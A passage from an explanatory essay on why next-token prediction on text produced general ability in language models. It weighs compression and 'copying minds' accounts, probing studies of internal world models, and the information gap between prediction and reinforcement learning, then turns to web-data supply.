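The total falls smoothly as a power of *n*, even if the model acquires each skill suddenly. The theory also implies that a large model learns rare things last, but these may not be deep. The last bits might come from working out alibis or from memorizing the middle names of minor politicians. Gwern similarly worries that a model could keep absorbing surface detail without ever learning the reasoning.

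There is decent evidence that language models become fluent before they acquire much knowledge, and fluency seems to need much less training. GPT-2 had learned few facts, but *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that models of its size already predict both activity in the brain's language areas and the extra time people take to read a sentence with a surprising word. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek trained a model with 1.7 billion weights and measured its loss at different distances into a text. Its predictions from short stretches quickly came close to their best, while its use of distant context improved slowly throughout training.

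Scheibner and colleagues also found that modern models' loss on web pages was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context, and that a growing share of tokens became almost certain. Shannon had thought that the benefit of seeing more text might level off after about 100 letters. Repeated names and phrases could explain part of the continued improvement. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a different explanation, that a reader keeps learning which "grammar" a document follows, though its equations fit the data about equally well over a wide range of settings.

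The structure of a text's meaning may also make it predictable. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, had a language model divide stories into a few coherent parts, then divide those parts again, and so on down to single words. They calculated that a random tree with up to four branches at each point would have about 3.6 bits of uncertainty per token, close to a language model's actual loss of 3.7 on 925 stories. Children's stories had fewer branches and were easier to predict, while poetry had more and was harder. This pattern offers some support for the idea, but the calculation uses only the sizes of the parts, not their content, so the close match for fiction may be partly luck.

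Gwern's comparison with people is harder to defend. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues had people play the next-token game on web text and found them consistently worse at it than even small language models that could barely reason. A model can make up for poor predictions on passages that require reasoning with better predictions of stock phrases and formatting. A loss as low as a person's therefore doesn't establish that a model understands as much as a person does. Gwern's condition was stricter, that the model should predict *every* passage as well as a person would, but the loss is an average and can't show whether a model meets it.

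### A compact medium, or a record of minds?

Gwern's argument applies to any data with enough structure. Perfectly predicting a video of someone putting ice cream in a freezer would also require modeling the laws of physics. The argument therefore doesn't explain why text in particular worked.

Rothschild answers that language leaves out irrelevant detail. Thirty seconds of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as all of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" needs roughly 200 bits, while 15 seconds of video of the theft would need about 12 million. The video also records details such as the thief's jacket and the colour of the lock, but almost none of this helps predict what happens next, such as the owner walking home.

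The extra detail makes prediction harder because it multiplies the possibilities. A model that guessed evenly among GPT-3's tokens would need less than 16 bits to encode each one. One of the small greyscale images in Delétang and colleagues' test would take 16,384 bits to encode this way, because it has 2,048 pixels with 256 possible shades each. Rothschild acknowledges that the difficulty also depends on how probable the possibilities are. The paper argues that "natural language makes general inference computationally tractable" because a writer has already turned the scene into objects, people and events, so the model can start by working out what follows from them.

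Language can describe almost anything people care about, and do it briefly. Compactness alone is not enough, since chess notation is more compact than English but can only describe chess.

The roboticist Sergey Levine has a different explanation. Levine, who writes the blog *Learning and Control*, argued in the June 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* that language models may not learn about the world in the way people do at all. People observe the world and form ideas about it. A language model observes what people write after they have done so, and copies the way their minds work. Levine describes this as an extremely indirect way of scanning human brains. It would explain why video models had not matched language models, since a camera records the world but not anybody's thoughts about it. (Some newer video models do appear to reason.)

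Levine also accepts much of what Rothschild says. In the interview *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Patel asked why video models had been less robust than language models, and Levine described a camera pointing out of a window. A model trained on that video could lower its loss by learning how pedestrians behave or by learning about water droplets in the clouds. It could spend a long time on the clouds before it got to the pedestrians, whereas a model trained on text learns from material in which somebody has already chosen what matters.

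Ordinary text is both compact and the work of human minds, so it cannot show which of the two accounts is right. The accounts have different implications for data with only one of these properties. For example, a simulator might print accurate, varied descriptions of an invented world in a language-like code, with no human author. On Rothschild's account, training on this output should produce general reasoning, as long as the code could describe enough kinds of thing. On Levine's account, the output would contain no reasoning to copy. Long recordings of people talking through problems capture minds at work, but in a bulky form. Levine's account suggests they should teach reasoning, given enough computing power, while Rothschild's suggests that their bulk would hinder learning.

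Nobody has run either test at full scale, but in 2025 Hu and colleagues ran a small version of the first. They trained models on strings from formal languages, such as correctly nested brackets, before training them on English. No person wrote the strings, and they are not about anything. Even so, a model with a billion weights trained this way needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on English as one trained only on English. Some of what models learn from text is therefore abstract structure that doesn't have to come from a mind. But the models still needed English to learn anything about the world.

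The accounts also imply different limits. A system that copies human thinking should be weakest on problems no one has thought through yet, but there is no obvious reason for that limit if the system reasons well because its medium is efficient. Results from the latest systems can't settle the question, because their developers also train them by trial and error.

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) combines the two ideas, arguing that words are compact because generations of people have worked on them. Few people could invent a system of number words, but any child can learn one, and adults who have grown up without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even when everyone around them uses numbers. A model that learns to predict text picks up thousands of these ready-made abstractions. Lupyan and colleagues expect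 that AI trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogy and with understanding what others are thinking. Their view seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, though it is the hardest to refute because it allows for either cause.

### Which documents teach reasoning?

If models copy reasoning from text, we should be able to find the text they copied it from. Laura Ruis and colleagues tried this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They took two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 5 million documents from the models' training data. For each document, they estimated how much a little more training on it would have raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. They did this by comparing the direction in which training on the document would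 move the weights with the direction that would make the answer more likely. The method is approximate because retraining a model without each document would take far too much computation.

Factual and reasoning questions gave very different results. For factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. For simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. The documents that most influenced the math answers showed how to solve that kind of problem, often with different numbers or in computer code, and a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others. The models had apparently learned a procedure from many worked examples rather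 than recalling each answer.

This fits Levine's picture of a model copying how people think. It fits Rothschild's about as well, since a worked solution is also a very compact one. There is also contrary evidence. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that the model GPT-J was much better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its training data than with rare ones, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. Someone who had really learned to multiply would do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J was a small and early model, but the result suggests that models learn procedures gradually, starting with familiar cases.

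Experiments that change the training data support the prominence of code in Ruis and colleagues' results. In 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues, also at Cohere, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights with and without code. Adding code improved scores on reasoning tests in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, and on tests of general knowledge by up to 4.2%. Code spells out every step and uses names consistently, so predicting it could plausibly teach a model to work in steps and keep track of what each name refers to. But the gains are modest, and Petty and colleagues found in the same year that more code improved mathematics and tasks with structured answers while making models worse at some tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. Code therefore seems useful as a supplement to prose rather than a substitute for it.

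The way topics are arranged in text may matter as much as any type of document. In 2022 Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on sequences of labelled handwritten characters. When the same character appeared several times in a sequence, and there were very many different characters, the networks learned to work out labels from the examples in the sequence, even for characters they had never seen. When characters were spread evenly across sequences, the networks memorised the labels instead. Words in text also cluster. "Stoat" is a rare word, but a page that uses it once will probably use it again. This clustering may explain how GPT-3 became able to learn from examples in its input. Since the experiment used pictures, other data with the same pattern might teach that ability too.

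Text also mostly discusses things alongside closely related things. A page about a composer may name the town where he was born, and another may name the river that runs through the town, but perhaps no page connects the composer with the river. Prystawski and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 2023. Their models linked distant items much better when they first wrote out the items in between, and the benefit disappeared when the training data lacked this pattern. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model reach conclusions that none of its documents contain.

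### The octopus on the telegraph cable

A more basic objection is that text contains only words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear, so it has no useful advice.

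Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between a form of words and what a speaker wants to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment has only the forms, so they argue that it cannot learn the meanings, however many messages it reads. In their view, the same is true of any model trained on text alone.

The octopus argument has done badly as a prediction about behaviour, since current assistants give sensible advice about bears. Its defenders can fairly reply that the internet is full of such advice, while the cable carried only two people's conversations. But that would mean the octopus fails because it has too few messages, not because messages are the wrong kind of thing to learn from.

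The point about meaning is harder to dismiss, because better answers alone can't refute it. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen replied in 2023 that people can refer to Aristotle without having met him, because his name reached them through a chain of speakers that began with people who knew him. They argued that a model's words belong to the same chain. Whether that is enough for the words to refer depends on one's theory of reference. Rothschild sets this question aside and asks only whether a system draws good inferences.

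A related complaint is that text leaves out detail. According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta and New York University call text "a lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows. A description of cracking an egg, for example, doesn't specify how hard to tap it. Rothschild counts this lack of detail as an advantage. Although it would badly hurt a model that had to ride a bicycle, it helps a model reason about a stolen one.

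### Looking for the world inside the network

Researchers can test part of the octopus argument directly by checking whether a network trained only on sequences of symbols learns to track the things that produced them. Kenneth Li and colleagues did so in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares in the order of play. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but only 0.01% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves.

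To find out how, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of every square from Othello-GPT's internal values. The probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with around a quarter for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The researchers then altered the internal values so that the probe would read a different board, for example with one disc changed from black to white. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to suit the new board, averaging 0.12 mistakes per case when checked against it, compared with 2.68 when the values were left alone. This shows that the network uses its information about the board to make predictions, rather than merely containing it.

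In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT records squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A much simpler probe can read the squares in that form. In 2025 Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven types of language model and found similar representations of the board in all of them.

Critics have questioned how much of a model of the game this is. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong found that Othello-GPT works out the board with a large collection of separate rules of thumb, many of which apply to only a few squares. Othello is also an unusually easy case, because it has 64 squares and exact rules, and 20 million games cover it thoroughly. The world is much larger, and ordinary text records it much less completely.

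In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for that larger world in Llama 2. They gave the model the names of tens of thousands of places and trained a simple probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal values. On places not used in training, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in location worldwide, but less than half within New York City. Other probes could estimate when historical figures lived and when songs, films and books came out.

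Text can yield a map of this kind even if nobody writes down coordinates. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan estimated the positions of American cities from how often newspapers mentioned them together. In 2026, Karkada and colleagues argued that how often two months, years or cities occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are, and that this is enough to make a model arrange months in a circle and places on a map. Newspapers mention Dallas and Houston together because the two cities are near each other, so word counts are evidence about the world, even though critics see the maps as a by-product of those counts. Finding a map with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it to answer questions, since a probe can also pick up information that plays no part in the answer.

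In a few cases, researchers have shown that a full-sized model uses the internal features they found in it. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features that stood for Texas, although the question never mentions it. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

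More evidence comes from comparing models trained on language with models trained on images. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which claims that the two kinds of model are converging on the same picture of the world. In their paper, the models did agree more as they improved, but the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 2026, Gröger and colleagues found that much of the apparent convergence on some measures came from the size of the networks. After they corrected for this, the models still tended to agree on which things are similar to which. This finding is weaker than the original hypothesis, but it still means that models can learn some of the same distinctions from text as from images.

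The most serious doubts come from cases where prediction is nearly perfect but the model of the world behind it is wrong. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on lists of turns from taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave legal directions almost every time. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those directions included streets that do not exist, at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut the accuracy of one network from nearly 100% to 67%.

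In 2025 the same group trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which ought to be easy for a system that had discovered gravity. The formula that best described its answers was nothing like Newton's, and it changed from one set of solar systems to the next. The network had found some other way to predict orbits. Gwern argues that perfect prediction of everything would take real understanding, but training only rewards whatever works on the available data. A language model has an advantage over the orbit network because its training text includes Newton's law and three centuries of people explaining it, so it doesn't have to discover gravity from the positions of planets.

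## Why is learning by prediction cheaper than learning by trial and error?

A model can benefit from the information in text only if developers can afford to train on it. Training a model to predict text is cheap partly because it requires no labels or environment, and partly because every token gives the model something to learn from.

### No labels and no environment

In the early 2010s, the best neural networks for images learned from pictures that people had labelled. The most influential collection was ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built from pictures on the web. They started with nearly a billion candidates and paid about 49,000 people in 167 countries to check what the pictures showed. They ended up with about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories.

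ImageNet's labels hold little information for the work they took. Each label picks one of 22,000 categories, which takes at most log₂ 22,000, or 14.4 bits, so all 14 million labels hold at most about 200 million bits. A language model's loss is roughly 3 bits per token for most of its training. At that rate, about 70 million tokens of text supply as many bits as the labels. That is the length of 500 to 600 novels, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 4,000 times as much text.

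At one cent per token, labeling the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3.1's training data would have cost $150 billion, more than anyone could have paid.

Reinforcement learning can also work without labels, but it needs tasks and a way to score attempts at them. A program can check a sum or test repaired software, but somebody first has to write the problem and the test. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models this way, describes an attempt to train a model with 14 billion weights to fix bugs in real software. The model had only about 280 bugs to practise on, too few for such a hard task.

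A model learning by trial and error also has to produce its own data, whereas a model learning by prediction can train on web pages that already exist. In each attempt to fix a bug, the model issued about ten commands, and the training system had to run each one on a copy of the software, return the result and test the repair at the end.

Attempts are slow to produce even when no outside program has to run. A model writes one token at a time, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 consecutive runs of the network. Chips do this inefficiently because they must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token. Developers recover some of the lost efficiency by generating many attempts at the same time.

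A model learning by prediction doesn't have to wait for feedback, because the true text already exists. A transformer can make every prediction in a passage at once, as long as it blocks each one from using later words. A single backward pass then computes corrections to the weights from all the losses.

### Thirty thousand bits against one

The philosopher Toby Ord quantified the difference in an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on reinforcement learning. An untrained model assigns roughly equal probability to each of GPT-3's 50,257 tokens, so the true next token gives it about 16 bits of information (log₂ 50,257). This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 bits when training is well under way and the model can use the context. It stays near 3 bits for most of the run.

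In reinforcement learning on a task that the model either passes or fails, a whole episode gives at most one bit. Episodes can be long. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and a later version used about 23,000. For 10,000 tokens, the comparison is:

prediction: 10,000 tokens × 3 bits = 30,000 bits

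reinforcement learning: 1 episode × 1 bit = 1 bit at most

The gap widens as tasks get longer. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt. Prediction would give 3 million bits over that many tokens, while reinforcement learning would give at most one bit.

Ord points out that all these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. Some of the 3 bits can't be learned at all. For example, even a perfect model of the world would often fail to predict the name that follows "Hello, my name is".

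Ord checks the 3-bit figure against the size of GPT-4, assuming that the model has about a trillion 32-bit weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That gives it about 3 bits of storage per token, which is almost exactly the same figure. The match is probably a coincidence, because a network can't fill its weights with knowledge that efficiently. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, so GPT-4 would have kept only 0.2 bits per token. Even at that rate, it would have kept 2,000 bits from 10,000 tokens, compared with at most one bit from an episode of the same length.

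*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, a company that sells tools for training models, makes a similar calculation. It counts 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning on top of a base model. At most one bit per episode came from the scores, for a total of at most 5.3 million bits. Predicting text at 3 bits per token provides the same number of bits from about 1.8 million tokens, roughly two and a half times the length of *War and Peace*.

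Even 5.3 million bits is probably too high, because DeepSeek had the model try each question 16 times. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with short proofs of these limits, shows that if a question has a single right answer, the scores for *K* attempts carry at most log₂(*K* + 1) bits in total. For 16 attempts that is about 4 bits, not 16, which would bring DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total down to about 1.4 million.

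### When success is rare

An episode gives a full bit only if the model passes half the time. If it nearly always fails, another failure is no surprise. For a probability of success *p*, the average information in a pass or fail is the binary entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Suppose that a model succeeds in one of every thousand episodes, so *p* is 0.001. A success provides almost 10 bits of information, but it adds only 0.010 bits to the average because it is rare. A failure provides 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits per episode, so the model needs nearly 90 episodes to get one bit.

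The table compares this with seeing the right answer, for a question that has only one.

| Chance that the model's attempt is right | Average bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 19.9 |

The less a model knows, the more it learns from seeing an answer and the less it learns from a score. But *sft v rl* notes that the figures in the last column apply only if somebody else supplies the answer. A model that has to guess the answer at odds of 1 in 1,000 needs about a thousand attempts, so the average amount it learns per attempt is small again. Language models didn't have to guess, because people had already written the answers down on the internet.

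An episode also gives less information when success is nearly certain. At a 99% success rate, it gives 0.081 bits, the same as at 1%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay mentions this as a possible problem for developers who want to make a model more than 99% reliable, as many practical uses require.

A model that starts from random weights is in a far worse position than any row of the table. Suppose that the right answer is 10 tokens long and that the model picks each token at random from a list of 50,000. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is

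1/50,000¹⁰ ≈ 1/10⁴⁷

A computer that had tried to guess a particular ten-token sequence a billion times a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have guessed it correctly yet. A model that learns by prediction gets about 156 bits of information from seeing that sequence once.

If pretraining raises the probability of each correct token to one half, the chance of getting all ten right rises to 1 in 1,024. A developer can then run a few thousand attempts and expect some to succeed.

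This calculation assumes that only one answer counts and that the score is pass or fail. AlphaZero could start from random weights because neither assumption held. Playing against itself gave it an evenly matched opponent, and its search found better moves than its network would have chosen alone, which the network then learned to imitate. Few tasks outside games offer such an opponent or such a search.

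### What happens when every attempt fails

The usual way to train a language model by reinforcement is to have it try a question several times and compare the attempts. In the simplest version, a program scores each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success gets 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

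If all 16 attempts fail, the average score is 0 and so is every adjusted score. The weights therefore don't change, and the computation that produced the attempts is wasted. At a success rate of 0.1%, this happens to about 98% of groups.

The bug-fixing model in *What Broke & Why* had this problem. Its developers stopped the training from becoming unstable, but only about 5% of the model's attempts passed any test. Its average score stayed flat, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. When an attempt scored above zero, the developers could not tell from the score which of the ten or so commands had helped.

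Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested more directly how a model's initial chance of success affects learning. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation, about life being like a box of chocolates. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing it made no progress for 40 steps, then learned it. Another that began at about 0.5% never did. The second model was also smaller, so this comparison alone is weak. But the team also raised or lowered models' starting chances by first training them to produce or avoid the quotation. Models that started higher learned quickly, and those that started near zero failed to learn it.

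The same thing happens when the answer is a video. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video generators to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions. With a pass-or-fail score, the success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining dots without crossing lines, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

One remedy is to score partial success. Ord mentions that this could provide more than one bit per episode, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of the extra bits. The experiments give mixed results. Clay and colleagues also tried scoring outputs by how many letters separated them from the quotation, and report that a sufficiently detailed and accurate score can teach a model things it would almost never have produced by chance. But the program needs the quotation to compute that score, and developers who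 already have the quotation could simply train the model to predict it.

Partial scores that don't depend on knowing the answer are harder to get. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a map with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the route from the centre to a particular end. The model never succeeded. They tried four training methods, three of them designed to cope better with rare success, and all four failed. Two of the methods judge a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely, which doesn't help when no attempt succeeds. When the researchers used a stronger model to judge the steps in one of these methods, the small model still didn't learn and often filled its answers with repeated characters.

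The model eventually learned the ten-branch maps from a pass-or-fail score alone when half the training maps were easier, with five branches of five points each. It learned shortcuts from maps that were easy in other ways. With only two branches, it learned to check two branches and then guess, and with branches of only two points, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Someone therefore has to design a good sequence of examples, whereas pretraining works on text in more or less random order.

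### Testing the accounting

A few experiments compare the two kinds of learning on the same task. In the simplest, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small network had to memorise one number out of a range. When training showed it the number, it needed 2 episodes, however large the range. When the only feedback was whether its guess was right, it needed 19 episodes for a range of 10 numbers, 129 for 100 and 599 for 500. The post describes the gap at 100 numbers as about tenfold, but its figures give about 65-fold. The network did worse when its guesses were scored on how close they were than when they were marked only right or wrong. This is a toy example that mostly confirms the arithmetic, and the author's attempt to repeat it with a language model failed.

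Better evidence comes from training that keeps the model's own attempts but scores every token instead of giving each attempt a single score. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a student model attempts a problem and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token the student wrote. Training discourages the tokens to which the teacher gives a low probability. The post compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won, and this method to having a coach grade every move.

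The post cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who found that reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of chip time to raise a student model's score on AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%. Scoring every token reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours, about a tenth of the time. A saving is expected from the accounting, but this one is far smaller than 30,000 to 1.

The comparison leaves out the resources needed to produce the teacher, which had to learn mathematics somehow. If every model learned from a teacher, none could surpass the best teacher available. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, conclude that a single score is most useful for a model that can explore and find better ways of doing things, while token-by-token teaching is better for compressing what such a model has found. People had already done much of the exploring, and written down what they found, by the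 time anyone trained a language model on their writing.

A third kind of test measures how much capacity a model needs to store what it learns. If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to hold them. Thinking Machines froze a model with 8 billion weights, added a small set of new ones (about 3 million at the smallest setting), and trained only those on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. By the one-bit rule, the scores could supply at most 320,000 bits. As predicted, training only the new weights worked as well as training the full model. In training by prediction on large datasets, small sets of new weights ran out of capacity and did worse than full training.

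In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further. They used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%, compared with 83% when they trained the same 13 numbers to predict worked solutions. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from how they measured the starting score, since another table in the paper puts the untrained model at 88.2%. The advantage over prediction doesn't depend on the starting score, and it persisted when they trained 120 numbers.

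### Why so few bits can do so much

The result with 13 numbers supports the accounting, but it also shows that the number of bits is a poor guide to their usefulness. With reinforcement learning, a few hundred or a few thousand updates to the weights can take a language model from barely managing a type of problem to solving it almost every time, and sometimes ten are enough for a clear gain. Ten updates of the size that DeepSeek used involve 5,120 attempts, which provide at most 5,120 bits. Prediction gets that many bits from fewer than 2,000 tokens, but training on so few tokens would make no visible difference to a model's mathematical ability.

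The best explanation is that the two kinds of training provide bits of information about different things. To predict a worked solution to an algebra problem, a model has to guess whether the writer calls the unknown *x* or *n*, writes "so" or "hence", and explains a step or skips it. Most of the loss comes from choices like these, which don't affect whether the answer is right. A pass-or-fail score depends only on whether it is right. Ord similarly points out that a model needs many bits to learn the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which is worth very little to anyone.

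Morris and colleagues explain how training by trial and error separates the useful part of an attempt from the rest. Suppose a model solves a problem many times, sometimes writing "hence" and sometimes checking its arithmetic. "Hence" appears about equally often in right and wrong attempts, so the updates that make it more likely and less likely cancel out. Checking appears more often in right attempts, so the updates in its favour add up. A single written solution doesn't show which of its features mattered, so a model learning to predict it has to learn them all.

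This would also explain why training a model to predict its own successful attempts tends to improve it less than reinforcement learning does, even though prediction provides a signal at every token. Both methods train on the same attempts, so the difference must come from how they use them.

But a few relevant bits are enough only if the model is already close to the goal. Twenty bits can single out one behaviour from a million, but this helps only if the model already has behaviours worth choosing. A pretrained model can already write proofs, check sums and start again after a mistake, though not reliably, and reinforcement learning can make it do these things more often. (Whether it can also add new abilities is disputed.) A network with random weights has none of these abilities, and learning English, arithmetic and the names of things takes far more bits than scores could supply. The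 game agents that started from random weights had to use their scores even to learn to see, which helps explain why they needed so much practice.

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model predicts examples of the behaviour they want, such as using software tools over many steps, because ordinary web pages contain few such examples. The extra training makes the model succeed often enough for its scores in reinforcement learning to be informative.

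The reply therefore qualifies the comparison, but the conclusion still holds. Reinforcement learning is efficient for improving a capable model on a chosen task, but impractical for making a model capable in the first place.

Ord makes a compatible argument about the breadth of learning. A score carries information about one task. A model trained on web text for its mathematics and code also learns about fashion, the politics of the Ming dynasty, Harry Potter fan fiction and thousands of other subjects that nobody had in mind. This is why people kept finding abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that OpenAI had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning, whose gains should stay closer to the tasks that developers choose. This is a hypothesis, but it is central to explaining why general ability came from prediction.

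### Does the gap grow with scale?

Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the shortage of information also means that scaling up reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. Judging from OpenAI's charts, raising a model's score on AIME from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting the model write for longer before it answers achieves the same gain with 100 times as much computation. The early gains from reinforcement learning still added little to the total computation, because developers had been using almost none of it. On Ord's illustrative figures, it added about 1% to the computation used to train o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and ten times as much of it added about 10% for its successor, o3.

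Getting less information per token doesn't by itself explain why reinforcement learning scales poorly. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than prediction, every gain would take 10,000 times as much computation, but each further gain would require multiplying computation by the same factor as in prediction. To explain the poor scaling, the disadvantage has to grow during training. It probably does, since models write longer attempts as they learn to reason, and longer attempts mean fewer bits per token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts grew from a few hundred tokens to around 10,000. This growth could explain part of the poor scaling, but probably not all of it.

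In October 2025 Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Models have kept improving quickly since then, and the score of OpenAI's best model on Epoch's index has risen from 150 to 166. Developers don't publish how much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, so the forecast is hard to check, but a shortage of information to learn from has not stopped progress.

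### Video has the same advantages

All of these advantages extend beyond text. Predicting the next frame of a video also needs no labels or environment, and a model can train on many frames at once.

Video gives a model far more bits than text does, but many of them repeat the previous frame or record irrelevant detail. A model that predicts video therefore has the same difficulty as one that predicts the wording of an algebra solution, on a far larger scale. One of the small greyscale images in the compression test by Delétang and colleagues holds as many bits as an untrained model could get from about 1,000 tokens of text, and a second of film has 24 or more frames, which are usually much larger.

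The low cost of prediction can therefore explain why text beat trial and error, but it can't explain why text beat video.

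## How much text is there, how much is needed, and why was it nearly free?

Learning by prediction needs no labels, but it needs a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 results imply that a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 100 billion weights should therefore be trained on about 2 trillion tokens, the length of 16 million novels.

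### From web pages to a training set

Most of this text comes from the web, and most developers start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its archive holds more than 250 billion pages, but developers discard nearly all of it. DCLM, an English dataset that Li and colleagues released in 2024, is a well-documented example. They made it in four steps.

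1. **Extraction.** A program pulls the readable text out of each page and drops the menus, scripts and layout code. A page's full file is typically 10 to 20 times as large as the text in it. From all the crawls up to the end of 2022, this step produced 240 trillion tokens.
2. **Rules.** Simple tests remove pages that are not in English, are too short, repeat themselves or come from unwanted sites.
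3. **Deduplication.** Common Crawl visits many pages again and again, and sites copy from one another. A program keeps a record of the short runs of words it has already met, and deletes passages made up mostly of familiar ones.
4. **Quality filtering.** A small classifier scores what is left. Li and colleagues trained it to tell ordinary web pages from two kinds of clear explanation, namely answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the top tenth.

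About 3.8 trillion tokens remained after filtering, or 1.6% of the extracted text. A model with 7 billion weights, trained mostly on this data, did about as well across 53 language tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computation to train. But later in 2024, Nvidia researchers pointed out that the strict filtering used for datasets like DCLM removes about 90% of the usable web, which leaves too little text for the largest training runs. They filtered less strictly and had a model rewrite some of the text to produce more.

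The amount of text used in the largest training runs grew about 120-fold from 2020 to 2025, or about 2.6-fold a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, though models wrote some of Qwen3's training text. Even small models now train on trillions of tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes Mellum 2, a coding and general-purpose model with 12 billion weights that was trained on about 10.6 trillion.

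### Three hundred trillion tokens

Growth at that rate has to meet a limit, and the best-known attempt to find it comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised heavily in 2024. They use Google's index to estimate the number of pages on the public web, and Common Crawl to estimate how much text a page holds:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

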